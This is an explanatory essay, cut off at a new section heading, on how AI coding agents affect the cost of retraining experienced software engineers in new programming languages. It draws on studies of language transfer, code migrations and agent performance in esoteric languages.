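# Retraining experienced software engineers when AI coding tools change their languages and frameworks

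## What changing programming languages costs an experienced engineer

Most software engineers spend years working in a handful of programming languages, and some of what they know stops being useful when their employer changes its technology. An employer may switch because the old language runs too slowly, because the supplier of an important tool has stopped maintaining it, or because few job applicants still know the language. The engineers then learn the replacement on paid time, and for a while they work more slowly and make more mistakes. The employer could avoid this expense by hiring people who already know the new language, but they would not know the employer's systems. With AI coding agents, which write and run code from instructions in ordinary language, an engineer can now produce code in a language she has never learned. How much of the retraining expense this removes depends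 on what the expense consists of.

### Languages, libraries, frameworks and paradigms

Programming languages such as Python, Java and Rust differ in what they permit as well as in spelling and punctuation. To keep a running total in Python, a programmer writes `total = 0` and can change the number later. In Rust, the line is `let mut total = 0;`, where `mut` (short for "mutable") allows the value to change. If the programmer omits `mut` but changes the total later, the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, reports an error and produces nothing to run.

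Nearly all programs use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. A Python programmer who wants the contents of a web page can call `requests.get(address)` from the Requests library. A Rust programmer would use a different library, with different function names and a different way of reporting that the page did not load. An engineer who changes languages therefore usually has to change libraries too, and a large system can depend on many of them.

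A framework is also ready-made code, but it sets the structure of the program and calls the engineer's code, rather than being called by it. In Django, a Python framework for websites, an engineer might write a function that builds a page showing a customer's orders, then register the page's web address. When a browser requests that address, Django receives the request and runs her function. She has to know when the framework will run her code and where each piece must go, and she can learn little of this from reading her own files. An engineer who changes frameworks can therefore have a lot to learn even if she stays in the same language.

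A programming paradigm is a broad way of organising a program. In the imperative style, the programmer gives the steps in order: set the total to zero, go through the payments one at a time, and add each payment above 100 dollars. In the declarative style, the programmer describes the result and leaves the steps to the system. The same sum in SQL, a language for querying databases, is `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payments WHERE amount > 100`. Other paradigms are defined by how they structure code. Object-oriented programs bundle data with the operations on it, and functional programs compute new values where an imperative program would overwrite old ones. Many languages allow several paradigms, so two engineers who both know Python may have quite different habits, and moving to a new language may or may not require a new way of thinking.

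### What years of experience consist of

Suppose an engineer has worked on a company's payment system in Python for ten years, and the company decides to rebuild part of it in Rust. Some of what she has learned is about Python itself, including its rules, its libraries and tools, the faults Python programs tend to have, and what a given error message probably means. She also knows the company's code base, including which file rounds the currency conversions, why an odd-looking check is there, and what broke the last time somebody removed it. She understands the business problem, including how refunds work and what time the banks settle. Finally, she has general engineering judgment, which is harder to define but includes splitting a large task into parts, choosing what to test, and seeing early that a design will cause trouble.

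After the move to Rust, most of her knowledge of Python is no longer useful in the rebuilt part, but her knowledge of refunds is as useful as before, and her judgment mostly is too. Her knowledge of the code base still helps if the team translates the old program piece by piece, but much of it goes out of date if the team designs the new system from scratch. If she had instead moved to another company to write Python, she could still have used her knowledge of the language but not of the old code base.

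*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) treats knowledge of a programming language as "task-specific human capital", a concept from Robert Gibbons and Michael Waldman. A worker can carry such skill to another employer but loses it when switching to another task. The paper also draws on a 1996 theory by Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko, in which switching technologies destroys part of a worker's expertise, and larger technological leaps destroy more. A sufficiently expert worker may therefore do best never to switch. This is a theoretical argument about workers in general, not a measurement of programmers, but it explains why retraining is a particular problem for experienced people. The payments engineer has to become good enough at Rust to make up for ten years of being good at Python, whereas a beginner has little to lose by changing languages.

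Seniority is therefore a poor guide to how well someone will manage a particular job in a new technology. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, of how people use its coding agent. It rates expertise task by task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if he can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

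### The parts of a retraining cost

For the employer, the expense of moving an experienced engineer to a new language has five parts.

1. Instruction. This covers courses, books and trainers' fees, and also the hours of colleagues who already know the language and stop their own work to teach it.
2. Paid time spent learning. The engineer draws her salary during hours in which she studies or practises and produces nothing that the employer can use.
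3. Lower output during ramp-up. Once she starts real work in the new language she is slower than she was in the old one. Ramp-up time is the time from starting in a new technology to reaching a stated level of output in it.
4. Errors and extra review. A newcomer to a language introduces faults that an established user would avoid. Colleagues have to read her code more closely, and some faults get past them. In a payment system, a fault that gets past them can charge customers the wrong amount.
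5. People who leave or do not manage the change. Some engineers would sooner find another job in the language they know, and some try the new one and never become productive in it. The employer has then paid for the retraining and must still recruit a successor, who arrives knowing the language but neither the code base nor the business.

Only the first of these costs is reliably invoiced. The others are part of ordinary payroll or appear months later as a late release or a resignation, so an employer that looks only at its training budget will see a small fraction of what it has spent.

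The parts of this cost are also easy to count twice. If an engineer spends every Friday on a course, her weekly output falls by about a fifth, and her salary for those Fridays and the lost output measure the same loss. Estimating the total in money therefore requires separating study hours from hours of slower work before pricing either.

Ramp-up time depends on the level of output chosen as its end point, so two companies could correctly report very different times for the same engineer. She may have a first small change accepted long before she returns to her old pace on routine work, and she may reach that pace well before she can find a subtle fault in someone else's code.

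### Completion tools, chat tools and coding agents

Programmers have used two kinds of AI tool, which Quispe and Xu distinguish by who carries out the work, not by the quality of the underlying AI model. The difference matters a great deal to someone who does not know the programming language.

A completion tool suggests the next few lines, or a whole function, while the engineer types. A chat tool answers questions and writes pieces of code in a separate window. Either way, the engineer does everything else. If the payments engineer asks a chat tool for a Rust function that checks refunds, she has to read the code, decide which file it belongs in, adapt it to the code around it and run it. When the compiler reports an error, she copies the message into the chat and tries the next suggestion. She needs to know some Rust to do this, if only to notice that the suggested code relies on a library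 the project does not use.

A coding agent carries out programming tasks from instructions in plain English. For example, an engineer might write that refunds above a certain sum now need a second approval. The agent searches the repository (the project's files and the history of changes to them), edits the files the rule affects, runs the compiler and the tests, and corrects any errors in its code, often repeating this many times before it returns a result. Giving an agent work in this way is called delegation. The engineer still has to say what she wants precisely enough, and check that the code does what it should by reading, testing or running it. This checking is called verification.

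The dates at which these tools reached the market, as Quispe and Xu give them, fall into two clusters.

| Date | Tool | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot, preview (general release June 2022) | completion |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | chat |
| March 2024 | Devin, an early agent | agent |
| November 2024 | Agent modes in the code editors Cursor and Windsurf | agent |
| February 2025 | Agent mode in GitHub Copilot; Claude Code, preview (general release May 2025) | agent |
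| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | agent |
| June 2025 | Google's Gemini CLI | agent |

Completion tools go back a little further, to Deep TabNine in 2019. The idea of an agent also predates the products. In 2023, several open-source projects, including AutoGPT and GPT-Engineer, put a chat model in a loop and gave it access to files. Users could delegate work to these programs, but the models of the time could not sustain it. Widely sold agents that could sustain it arrived between late 2024 and mid-2025.

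A product's name doesn't reliably indicate what kind of tool it is. GitHub Copilot was a completion tool for years before it gained an agent mode in February 2025. A 2022 measurement of "Copilot" is therefore of a tool that could not run tests, and it provides little evidence about what an engineer achieves by delegating.

By late 2026, engineers at the companies that build these agents write little code by hand. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, with engineers increasingly directing and reviewing the work (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the filing. In January 2026, leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic,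 OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

### Delivering software in a language and knowing the language

Before AI coding agents, an engineer who delivered a working Rust program almost certainly knew some Rust. She might have copied code from a forum or asked a colleague for help, but she could not get far without reading and writing the language herself. Retraining produced both working programs and knowledge of the language, so employers had no reason to distinguish between them.

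Engineers who delegate coding to an AI agent can deliver software in languages they can't write themselves. A payments engineer can describe a refund rule, have an agent write it in Rust, try it on a few dozen real refunds and put it into service, yet at the end of the week she may still be unable to write ten lines of Rust on her own. Quispe and Xu describe what has grown in such a case as "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". An engineer's production frontier is the set of languages in which she can deliver working software by any means, including agents. The payments engineer's now includes Rust, although her unaided skill in it, meaning what she can write, read and debug without AI, is close to nil.

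Whether that is good enough depends on the work. For an internal report that runs once a month, and whose figures somebody can check against last month's, delivery may be all the employer needs. But if a payment service fails at three in the morning, the agent may misread the cause, and then somebody has to understand the code. Not every engineer on the team needs to be able to do that. A company with twenty people working in Rust through agents might manage with three who know the language well, or those three might spend all their time reviewing the work of the other seventeen.

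The five parts of the cost depend on whether the employer needs only delivery or also unaided skill. If delivery is enough, most of the instruction and paid study could be unnecessary, and ramp-up could end at the first reliable feature. However, errors and review could well increase, because an engineer who cannot read the language fluently has fewer ways to notice mistakes. If the employer needs unaided skill, an agent saves much less, unless engineers learn the language while directing the agent.

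The code an engineer produces with an AI agent is weak evidence of what she knows. The number of languages in her published code shows how many she can produce code in, but it would be the same whether or not she understood the code. To test her knowledge, someone has to ask her to write the code, or explain why it fails, without the agent.

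## How AI coding tools change the languages and frameworks in use

An employer has to retrain experienced engineers only when its technology changes, and AI tools affect both how often that happens and what the engineers have to learn. AI models write some languages better than others, which gives teams a reason to choose those languages. They also make translating old code less work, so a company may go through with a change it has put off for years. The strongest agents can work in languages that barely appear in public code, which could lead teams to change languages more often or to see no need to change.

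### Languages that models write well

Models learn to program largely from public code, and there is far more of it in Python than in Stata, a language for statistical analysis. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's support for a language depends on the amount and variety of training data for it. A team choosing a language for a new service may therefore get much more help with some languages than with others.

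If an engineer doesn't name a language, the model picks one. Twist and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, gave eight models problems that could be solved in any language, and the models used Python in 90 to 97% of cases. They chose it 58% of the time for new projects to which it was poorly suited. They also tended to choose long-established libraries. This bias doesn't affect engineers who specify the language and libraries, so it matters most to those who have no strong preference or don't know the alternatives.

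Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, used the differences between languages to estimate how AI changed programmers' work. Ye had ChatGPT rate how helpful AI coding tools are for each language, from 0 to 1. Python scored 1, while Stata and the typesetting language TeX scored 0.5. Ye then averaged these scores for each developer, weighting them by how much code they had written in each language before Copilot's release. A developer with 80% Python code and 20% Stata code would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Using 26,026 GitHub accounts of developers at US public companies, Ye compared the highest-scoring 25% of accounts with the rest over the 18 months before and after Copilot's general release in June 2022.

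A chatbot's opinion is an unreliable measure, so Ye checked the scores against other data. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, growth in questions about a language after Copilot's release was 2.49 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 in the language's score, as would be expected if programmers were asking an AI tool instead. Programmers also produced more files and more lines in the high-scoring languages. This finding comes closest to showing that AI moves work between languages, although Python's popularity for building AI systems could explain some of it.

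Developers in the top quarter became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code to their company's projects in a given month. Nearly all of the gain came from those who had been on GitHub longer than the median developer. They did more both in well-supported languages they already used and in ones new to them. Copilot was mainly a completion tool in those years.

The effects on firms are much less certain. Ye estimates the value of a new open-source project from the company's share price in the three days after the project becomes public. By this measure, projects from teams with high AI scores lost 20.3% of their value after Copilot's launch. In the May 2025 version of the paper, Ye had found that they were worth 8% more. Ye has since changed who counts as a project's initiator and how the comparison allows for a project's topic, among other things. Because the estimate changed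 sign, employers can't use it to judge whether moving to a well-supported language is worthwhile. The 1.16-point result for individual developers is the same in both versions.

### TypeScript's rise on GitHub

GitHub goes further than Ye and names AI as a cause of changes in language use. In August 2025, TypeScript took first place in GitHub's language ranking for the first time, ahead of Python and JavaScript. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that more people choose a language if it works smoothly with AI, because developers come to associate particular technologies with convenience, and these associations influence what they use next and what they decide to learn.

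GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that TypeScript gained over a million contributors in a year, the largest absolute growth of any language. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that this was a 66% rise, to 2.63 million. Python gained 850,000 (48%) and finished about 42,000 behind TypeScript. JavaScript gained 427,000.

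TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. The programmer can declare that `amount` holds a number, and a checker will report an error if any code tries to put text there. An agent can run this checker on its own work and fix the errors it reports, which is a plausible reason for a team that uses agents to prefer TypeScript. The amount of public code is a less convincing explanation, because JavaScript also has a vast amount and grew far more slowly. TypeScript's growth may also have little to do with AI, since several popular web frameworks now create new projects in TypeScript by default. The ranking can't separate these causes, and GitHub, which sells Copilot, has an interest in the explanation based on agents.

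Even if AI caused the whole shift from JavaScript to TypeScript, it would have created little need for retraining, because most JavaScript code runs unchanged as TypeScript and engineers can add types a few at a time. Moving from Python to Rust is a much bigger step, but the signs of that shift are weaker. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) reports that Python ranked first and Rust had dropped out of the top ten in that month's TIOBE index, which counts search engine results. Dart entered the top 20 for the first time because of the success of Flutter, a framework for mobile apps. Dart's users mostly adopted the language because Flutter requires it.

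### Translating and upgrading existing code

Companies often keep old technology because replacing it would take engineers away from work that customers can see. AI reduces the engineering time that replacement takes, and several organisations have published figures on the reduction.

Some identifiers in Google's advertising system were 32-bit numbers, and the company was going to run out of them. Engineers had to find every place that used one and widen it to 64 bits. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 such migrations, which three developers carried out over twelve months. They submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, of which the AI model generated 69%. The developers, who already knew the languages involved, estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand, but there was no comparison group.

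Amazon used an AI tool to move its internal applications to Java 17, a newer version of the language. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the average upgrade had fallen from about 50 developer-days to a few hours, and that the company had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Developers accepted 79% of the generated changes as they were and revised or rejected the rest. Jassy didn't report how many faults appeared later. Amazon estimated the total saving at 4,500 developer-years, or roughly 20,000 applications at 50 days each and 220 working days a year. The saving is that large only if Amazon would otherwise have upgraded all of them by hand, and it might have left many of them alone.

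Neither company changed languages, but Andreas Kling, who leads the web browser project Ladybird, did in early 2026, when he moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling directed two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts, deciding what to translate and in what order. They produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, which Kling thought would have taken several months by hand. The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte, and the new version passed all of the roughly 65,000 tests that the old one had passed.

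Translation suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should output. An engineer who knows little Rust can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, whereas a new feature has no earlier version to compare with. Matching output isn't enough, though, because someone has to maintain the new code, and Kling's Rust still read like C++.

If these savings are typical, employers will probably carry out more migrations, and more engineers will find their code rewritten in a language they didn't choose. These engineers will also have less time to learn the language. A team can learn it during a three-year rewrite, but if an agent finishes in two weeks, the team is responsible for 25,000 lines of Rust before most of its members have written any.

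### Agents in languages they have hardly seen

The advantage of Python and TypeScript would shrink if agents could handle any language. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* with four esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and almost nobody uses for real work. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can turn in any of four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts.

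Six agents each got 80 short problems per language, such as sorting a list of whole numbers, and a reference card explaining the language. Each agent could run its code without limit and had three attempts to pass six hidden tests. Models had solved nearly all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty came from the language. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

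| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test built from real problems in Python projects, the best and worst of these coding agents score less than seven percentage points apart. A company that picks an agent for its Python performance may get very different results in an obscure language.

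The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed every test. In Python, the agent can name memory cells and reuse the code for adding two numbers, instead of tracking every position itself in Brainfuck, where one misplaced symbol can throw off everything after it.

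When Sharma and colleagues prohibited the technique, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 Brainfuck problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. With generators written in JavaScript instead of Python, the two agents solved 63 and 77. Describing the technique to weaker agents barely helped. Giving them ready-made helper code for building generators raised Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with that code.

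These agents coped with a strange language partly by working in a familiar one, so their scores are weaker evidence that they had mastered Brainfuck than they first appear. The AI companies don't publish their training data, so it's also uncertain how unfamiliar the languages were. The test problems were short, whereas a company's own configuration language or in-house framework would come with a large code base and perhaps no reference card. Still, an agent that can read a description, run code and correct itself doesn't need millions of public examples to be useful, so a move to Python is less urgent for an employer with an unusual language.

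### Reasons to keep the old language

If agents can work in any language, teams might change languages less often. Suppose an insurer's pricing system is written in a language few job applicants know, and its managers plan to rewrite it in Java only because they can't recruit. They would have much less reason to rewrite it if an agent could maintain the old code and one or two people understood it well enough to check the agent's work. If they cancelled the rewrite, the team would not have to learn Java.

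Other reasons to change languages or frameworks are as strong as before. An agent can't make a slow language fast enough for a trading system, and when a supplier stops fixing security faults in a framework, companies that use it have to replace it or take over the repairs. In those cases AI makes the change cheaper but no less necessary. I expect companies to carry out more of the migrations they wanted for technical reasons and fewer of those they wanted for recruitment.

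A team might also change languages while most of its engineers learn little of the new one. In Sharma's experiment, the Brainfuck was only an output, and anyone changing the program would have edited the Python. Engineers already treat machine code this way, rarely reading what the compiler produces. But an agent can misunderstand its instructions, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules and has become dependable through years of use. Engineers can therefore treat the new language like machine code only as far as they can trust or test what the agent delivers.

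### What adoption data can decide

Language rankings can show that activity has moved between languages, but they are much poorer evidence of who moved or why. GitHub's 2025 ranking counts contributors, and more than 36 million new developers joined in the year it covers, bringing the total to over 180 million, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. Almost 80% of new users tried Copilot in their first week, heise's *GitHub* reports, and AI may well have steered many beginners to TypeScript. The ranking counts a beginner who starts in TypeScript the same as a Java engineer with fifteen years' experience who switches to it, although only the engineer is retraining.

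Outsiders also cannot see much of the activity. It's FOSS reports that 81.5% of GitHub contributions are made in private repositories, where most companies keep their own software. Independent researchers mostly work from the public contributions, which have become harder to use. In September 2025, GitHub stopped naming each project's main language in its public record of events, according to *GitHub Language Trends*, an index built on those records. A change in the figures around that date may therefore reflect the change in method.

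Agents further complicate the counts because a language can now rise in an activity ranking when agents write more of it, even if no engineer has learned it. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that by September 2026 agents had written the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, up from 17% in March. Some indexes remove accounts that look automated, but they still count the work of agents that use an engineer's own account.

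Following the same developers over time, as Ye did, and counting the languages each of them uses would be more informative. This would still miss cases like the insurer that cancelled its rewrite, because a team that keeps its old language produces no change in the data. To find such cases, a researcher would have to ask companies which migrations they cancelled and why.

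## What carries over from one programming language to another

When an employer changes languages, its experienced engineers can still use some of what they know. An engineer with ten years of Python who is learning Rust already knows what variables, loops and functions are for. But some of what she knows about Python isn't true of Rust, and she can't tell in advance which parts. Psychologists call it transfer when earlier knowledge helps someone learn something new, and interference when it misleads them.

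An engineer's knowledge of one programming language can carry over to another in three layers. The first is syntax, the spelling and punctuation of the code. The second is the execution model, her idea of what the computer does when the code runs, such as whether giving a list a second name also copies the list. The third is idiom, the customary ways of solving problems in a language, so two programs can produce the same output while only one looks normal to people who use the language every day.

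### What experience saves

Wu and Anderson (1991), in *Knowledge Transfer among Programming Languages*, taught Prolog to 24 people at Carnegie Mellon University, 16 of whom already knew LISP. The languages belong to different paradigms, since LISP programs consist of functions, while a Prolog programmer states facts and rules and leaves the system to search for an answer. After three sessions of about two hours, everyone wrote Prolog programs that mostly processed lists. On the first three problems, the stronger LISP programmers took less than half as long as the people who knew no LISP, and the weaker ones took about 80% as long.

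Part of that lead came from the teaching materials. The LISP programmers got an introduction based on LISP and saw LISP solutions to half of the test problems, which cut their time on those problems by 42%. The gap between strong and weak LISP programmers is better evidence of transfer, because both groups had the same help and the weaker one had higher maths scores. But the strong LISP programmers may have been better programmers in general. Wu and Anderson found that they were usually good at other languages too, and attributed the advantage to experience with earlier languages as a whole.

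In three experiments reported in 1990, Wu and Anderson studied people who knew two programming languages and solved the same problem in both. Most reused their first algorithm in the second language, which saved them a lot of time. Even those who switched algorithms were faster the second time, presumably because they already understood the problem. Syntax habits from one language caused only minor errors in the other.

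*Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) reports that programmers who repeated a problem in a second language spent less time planning but about as long writing the code. When students learned a second language with a computer tutor, their first language made little or no difference to how fast they wrote code or how many errors they made. They read the instructions much faster, but only the passages about concepts the two languages share, such as variables and lists. These were short exercises, and planning probably takes up far more of the work on a real payment system, so experience may save more time there.

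### How earlier knowledge misleads

Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Here We Go Again*, looked for interference on Stack Overflow. They read 450 posts in which programmers related one language to another, 30 for each of 15 pairs of languages, and compared each programmer's assumption with the answer the programmer accepted. The assumption was wrong in 276 posts (61%). Shrestha and colleagues point out that this isn't an error rate. Programmers who guess right seldom need to post a question.

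Switching between similar languages was not reliably easier. Many Java programmers adopt Kotlin as a more concise replacement, but 24 of the 30 posts about Java and Kotlin contained a wrong assumption, compared with 14 of 30 for Java and C#. Some mistakes were serious. One programmer was used to PHP, which keeps information about a visitor's session on the server, and wanted to store it in the browser with JavaScript, where other users warned it would not be secure.

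Shrestha and colleagues also interviewed 16 professionals with between 5 and 31 years of experience who had recently taken up a new language. Few had been trained in it. All looked up features as they needed them, and many searched for the counterpart of something they already knew. This got them working quickly, but it misled them wherever the counterpart behaved differently. A programmer in neuroscience who had moved from R to Python kept forgetting that Python numbers the items of a list from 0 and R from 1, and lost five minutes at a time. A data scientist moving from Python to SAS, a statistics language, had to find out what SAS calls the charting procedure before looking up how to draw a chart. Several had to learn a new debugger or editor as well. To avoid carrying over wrong assumptions, an engineer who went from C# to Ruby tried treating everything as new, but this also meant giving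 up the help C# could have provided.

Whether knowledge of one language helps or misleads in another depends partly on how the new code looks. Tshukudu (2022), in *Understanding Conceptual Transfer in Students Learning a New Programming Language*, found that students moving between Python and Java assumed familiar-looking code would do what it did in their first language. Du, Schantong and Siegmund (2025), in *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends*, applied the same scheme to students who had learned C and were starting Java.

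| How the Java compares with C | Example | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks the same, works the same | `int number = 2;` creates a whole-number variable in both | Knowledge of C helps |
| Looks the same, works differently | Putting 10.5 into that variable: C drops the fraction, Java refuses to compile | Knowledge of C misleads |
| Looks different, works much the same | C groups data in a `struct`, Java in a class | The student doesn't recognise a familiar idea |

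Du and colleagues asked the students to predict what short pieces of Java would do. In 2023, before any teaching in Java, 63% of those who knew only C were right about a simple loop, but 12% were right on the question about 10.5. Another question assigned one object to a second variable and then changed it through the first. In Java both variables refer to the same object, whereas the equivalent C code makes a copy, and 7% answered correctly. The next year's students took the test after a Java tutorial, and 27% of the C group, which had only about 15 people, got that question right. Low scores don't prove that knowing C caused the mistakes, since only one of the seven students with no previous language was right on the question about 10.5.

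Professionals show a similar pattern. Tshukudu describes a study in which Deborah Armstrong and Bill Hardgrave tested 81 object-oriented developers on the definitions of programming concepts. The developers scored higher on concepts that had seemed entirely new or entirely familiar to them than on concepts that resembled an old one but had a different meaning.

### A list with two names

Suppose the payments engineer has a list of refund amounts. She gives it a second name and uses that name to add a refund. In Python she would write:

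```python
refunds = [20, 35]
pending = refunds
pending.append(50)
print(refunds)               # prints [20, 35, 50]
```

The second line doesn't copy anything. `refunds` and `pending` are two names for one list, so the new refund appears under both. In Rust, the nearest thing to a Python list is a vector, and she might write the same steps like this:

```rust
let refunds = vec![20, 35];
let mut pending = refunds;
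pending.push(50);
println!("{:?}", refunds);   // the compiler rejects this
```

A Python programmer would expect this to print all three amounts. But in Rust each value has a single owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. If both variables owned the vector, the program would free the same memory twice. The second line therefore moves the vector to `pending`, and the program can no longer use `refunds`. The compiler reports the error at the last line, but the cause is the second line, which looks normal to a Python programmer.

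The compiler's error message usually suggests copying the vector, which may lead her to a mistake the compiler won't catch. If she changes the second line to `let mut pending = refunds.clone();`, the program compiles but prints only 20 and 35, because she has added the new refund to the copy. To get the Python result, she has to declare `refunds` with `let mut` and write `let pending = &mut refunds;`, so that `pending` borrows the vector without owning it. Rust copies whole numbers on assignment, so she would also be wrong to conclude that assignment always moves a value.

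One professional whom Shrestha and colleagues interviewed, a C# programmer learning Rust, called the part of the compiler that enforces these rules "a very alien concept". Solutions that would have worked in C# didn't compile, and the programmer had to redesign them. According to the same study, C++ programmers already know a way of managing memory that resembles Rust's, but it differs enough to mislead them.

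### Old solutions in a new language

Interference from an old language is harder to detect when it affects idiom, because the program may still run correctly. Jean Scholtz and Susan Wiedenbeck (1990) watched five highly experienced Pascal and C programmers spend four hours on a text-processing problem in Icon, a language new to them. As Tshukudu recounts, about 40% of their difficulties concerned syntax and the meaning of code, and they resolved these fairly quickly. They had the most trouble planning a solution that suited Icon, and their programs were very inefficient. For example, they reversed text one character at a time, as they would have in Pascal, although Icon has a built-in function that does it in one step.

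Scholtz's 1989 dissertation, *A study of transfer of skill between programming languages*, describes programmers who repeatedly tried a plan, failed to carry it out with the language's features, and revised it. Anderson found the same attachment to old solutions among people who knew both Prolog and LISP well enough to choose. If they had solved a problem in Prolog first, they tended to use the same algorithm in LISP, even when a different one suited LISP better. They often kept the variable names too.

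Reusing a plan still makes sense when the languages are similar. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (1992), in *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language*, saw signs that it works less well when the languages differ more. Novices who knew some Pascal tended to do better in a more distant language if they built a new plan from its basic parts than if they recalled one from Pascal.

### Learning to think in objects

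A change of paradigm can make a programmer's usual plans unsuitable throughout a system. In procedural programming, procedures act on data that the program keeps separately. If a company refunds card payments and bank transfers in different ways, a procedural programmer might write one refund procedure that checks the kind of payment and follows the matching steps. In an object-oriented design, each kind of payment has its own refund operation, which the rest of the program calls without checking the kind. To add a third kind, the object-oriented programmer mostly writes new code, while the procedural programmer has to find and edit every procedure that checks the kind. However, the procedural design also compiles and runs in an object-oriented language, so an experienced programmer who keeps using it gets no error message.

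After the software repairs for the year 2000, many companies had too many procedural programmers and too few object-oriented ones. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* describes a course that taught experienced procedural programmers to think in objects before they began the usual training in object-oriented languages and design. With a grant from Boeing, the researchers followed the students for two years and compared them with colleagues who had only the usual training.

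A month after the course, the students had trouble remembering formal definitions, but they understood that the new approach was very different. After a year, when they had also taken classes in C++ or Java, they no longer explained objects in procedural terms, while their colleagues still said things like "Methods map to procedures." After two years both groups were working at about the same level, although the colleagues still made some of the procedural comparisons in interviews.

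The course seems to have helped programmers drop the old way of thinking sooner, but by the second year it had made little difference to how well they worked. Even the first-year result is uncertain, because the interviews recorded how the programmers talked about objects, not the quality of their code. The course had taught that objects require a different way of thinking, so those who took it may partly have been repeating what they had learned.

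Nelson, Armstrong and Nelson (2009) also found a gradual change in *Patterns of Transition*, with developers replacing their old concepts in steps and sometimes slipping back. Armstrong studied 148 procedural developers during retraining and found several points at which their learning stalled, according to the University of Arkansas' *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*. Time in training mattered most for learning basic concepts, but the number of different projects completed mattered more for combining objects into whole systems. An employer can't replace that practice with a longer course. Ross and Zhang note in *Structured Programmers Learning Object-Oriented Programming* that some programmers never make the change.

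### What an AI tool can supply

AI tools can supply almost all of the syntax an engineer needs. If Anderson's results hold for professional work, her years of Python would have saved her the least time on syntax anyway. She doesn't need to know much syntax to notice errors in it, because the compiler reports them. A chat tool also makes it easier to look things up, since she can describe a chart in Python terms and ask for the SAS term.

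The tools can also explain a new language's execution model by comparing it with a language the engineer knows. *It's Like Python But* (Shrestha, Barik and Parnin, 2018) describes a tool that taught R in this way. The 20 participants, from a graduate course, found the comparisons useful. The researchers had to prepare the material by hand, whereas an AI tool can write a comparison for almost any two languages on request. But an engineer who is sure that two variables refer to the same list has no reason to ask about it.

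Having an agent write the code doesn't fully solve this, because the engineer can still misread it, even if the agent knows Rust's rules. The students Du and colleagues tested made their mistakes while reading Java, not writing it. If an agent copies the vector of refunds, a Python programmer checking the code could wrongly assume that a refund added to the copy will also appear in the original. She could find the fault without understanding ownership by adding a refund and checking the day's total, but she would first have to suspect that the total might be wrong.

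She may also have fewer chances to discover a false assumption by accident. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 programmers, who reported searching documentation less and using a debugger less when they worked with AI. A debugger lets a programmer run code one line at a time and see what each variable holds, so it would show her that there are two vectors. The survey recorded the programmers' own impressions and didn't measure what they understood.

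AI tools can also write idiomatic code, but an engineer's instructions can lead them to use the idiom of her old language. If she tells an agent to reverse a text one character at a time, it will probably do that, and the program will pass any test that checks only the output. She or a colleague needs some knowledge of the new language's idiom to see that the code is slow or will be awkward to maintain. An engineer who asks for a procedure that checks every kind of payment may get one, even in an object-oriented language.

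In RailsAtScale's *AI Coding Agents Are Removing Programming Language Barriers* (July 2025), a Shopify engineer who had written only Ruby for ten years describes contributing to projects in C++, C and Rust within a few months. Claude was very helpful with the syntax and common patterns of Rust and C, and with general compiler theory, but much less reliable on the design of the particular project, Ruby's internals and its build system. Models have improved since then, so an engineer doing the same work today would probably find fewer gaps.

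The engineer estimated that Claude had halved the obstacles to learning, but the engineer also had expert colleagues who taught C, C++ and compilers. One person's experience can't show how much of the progress was due to Claude and how much to the colleagues. Sometimes the engineer and Claude both went in the wrong direction, and a colleague had to correct them.

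## How delegating work to an agent lowers the cost of entering a new language

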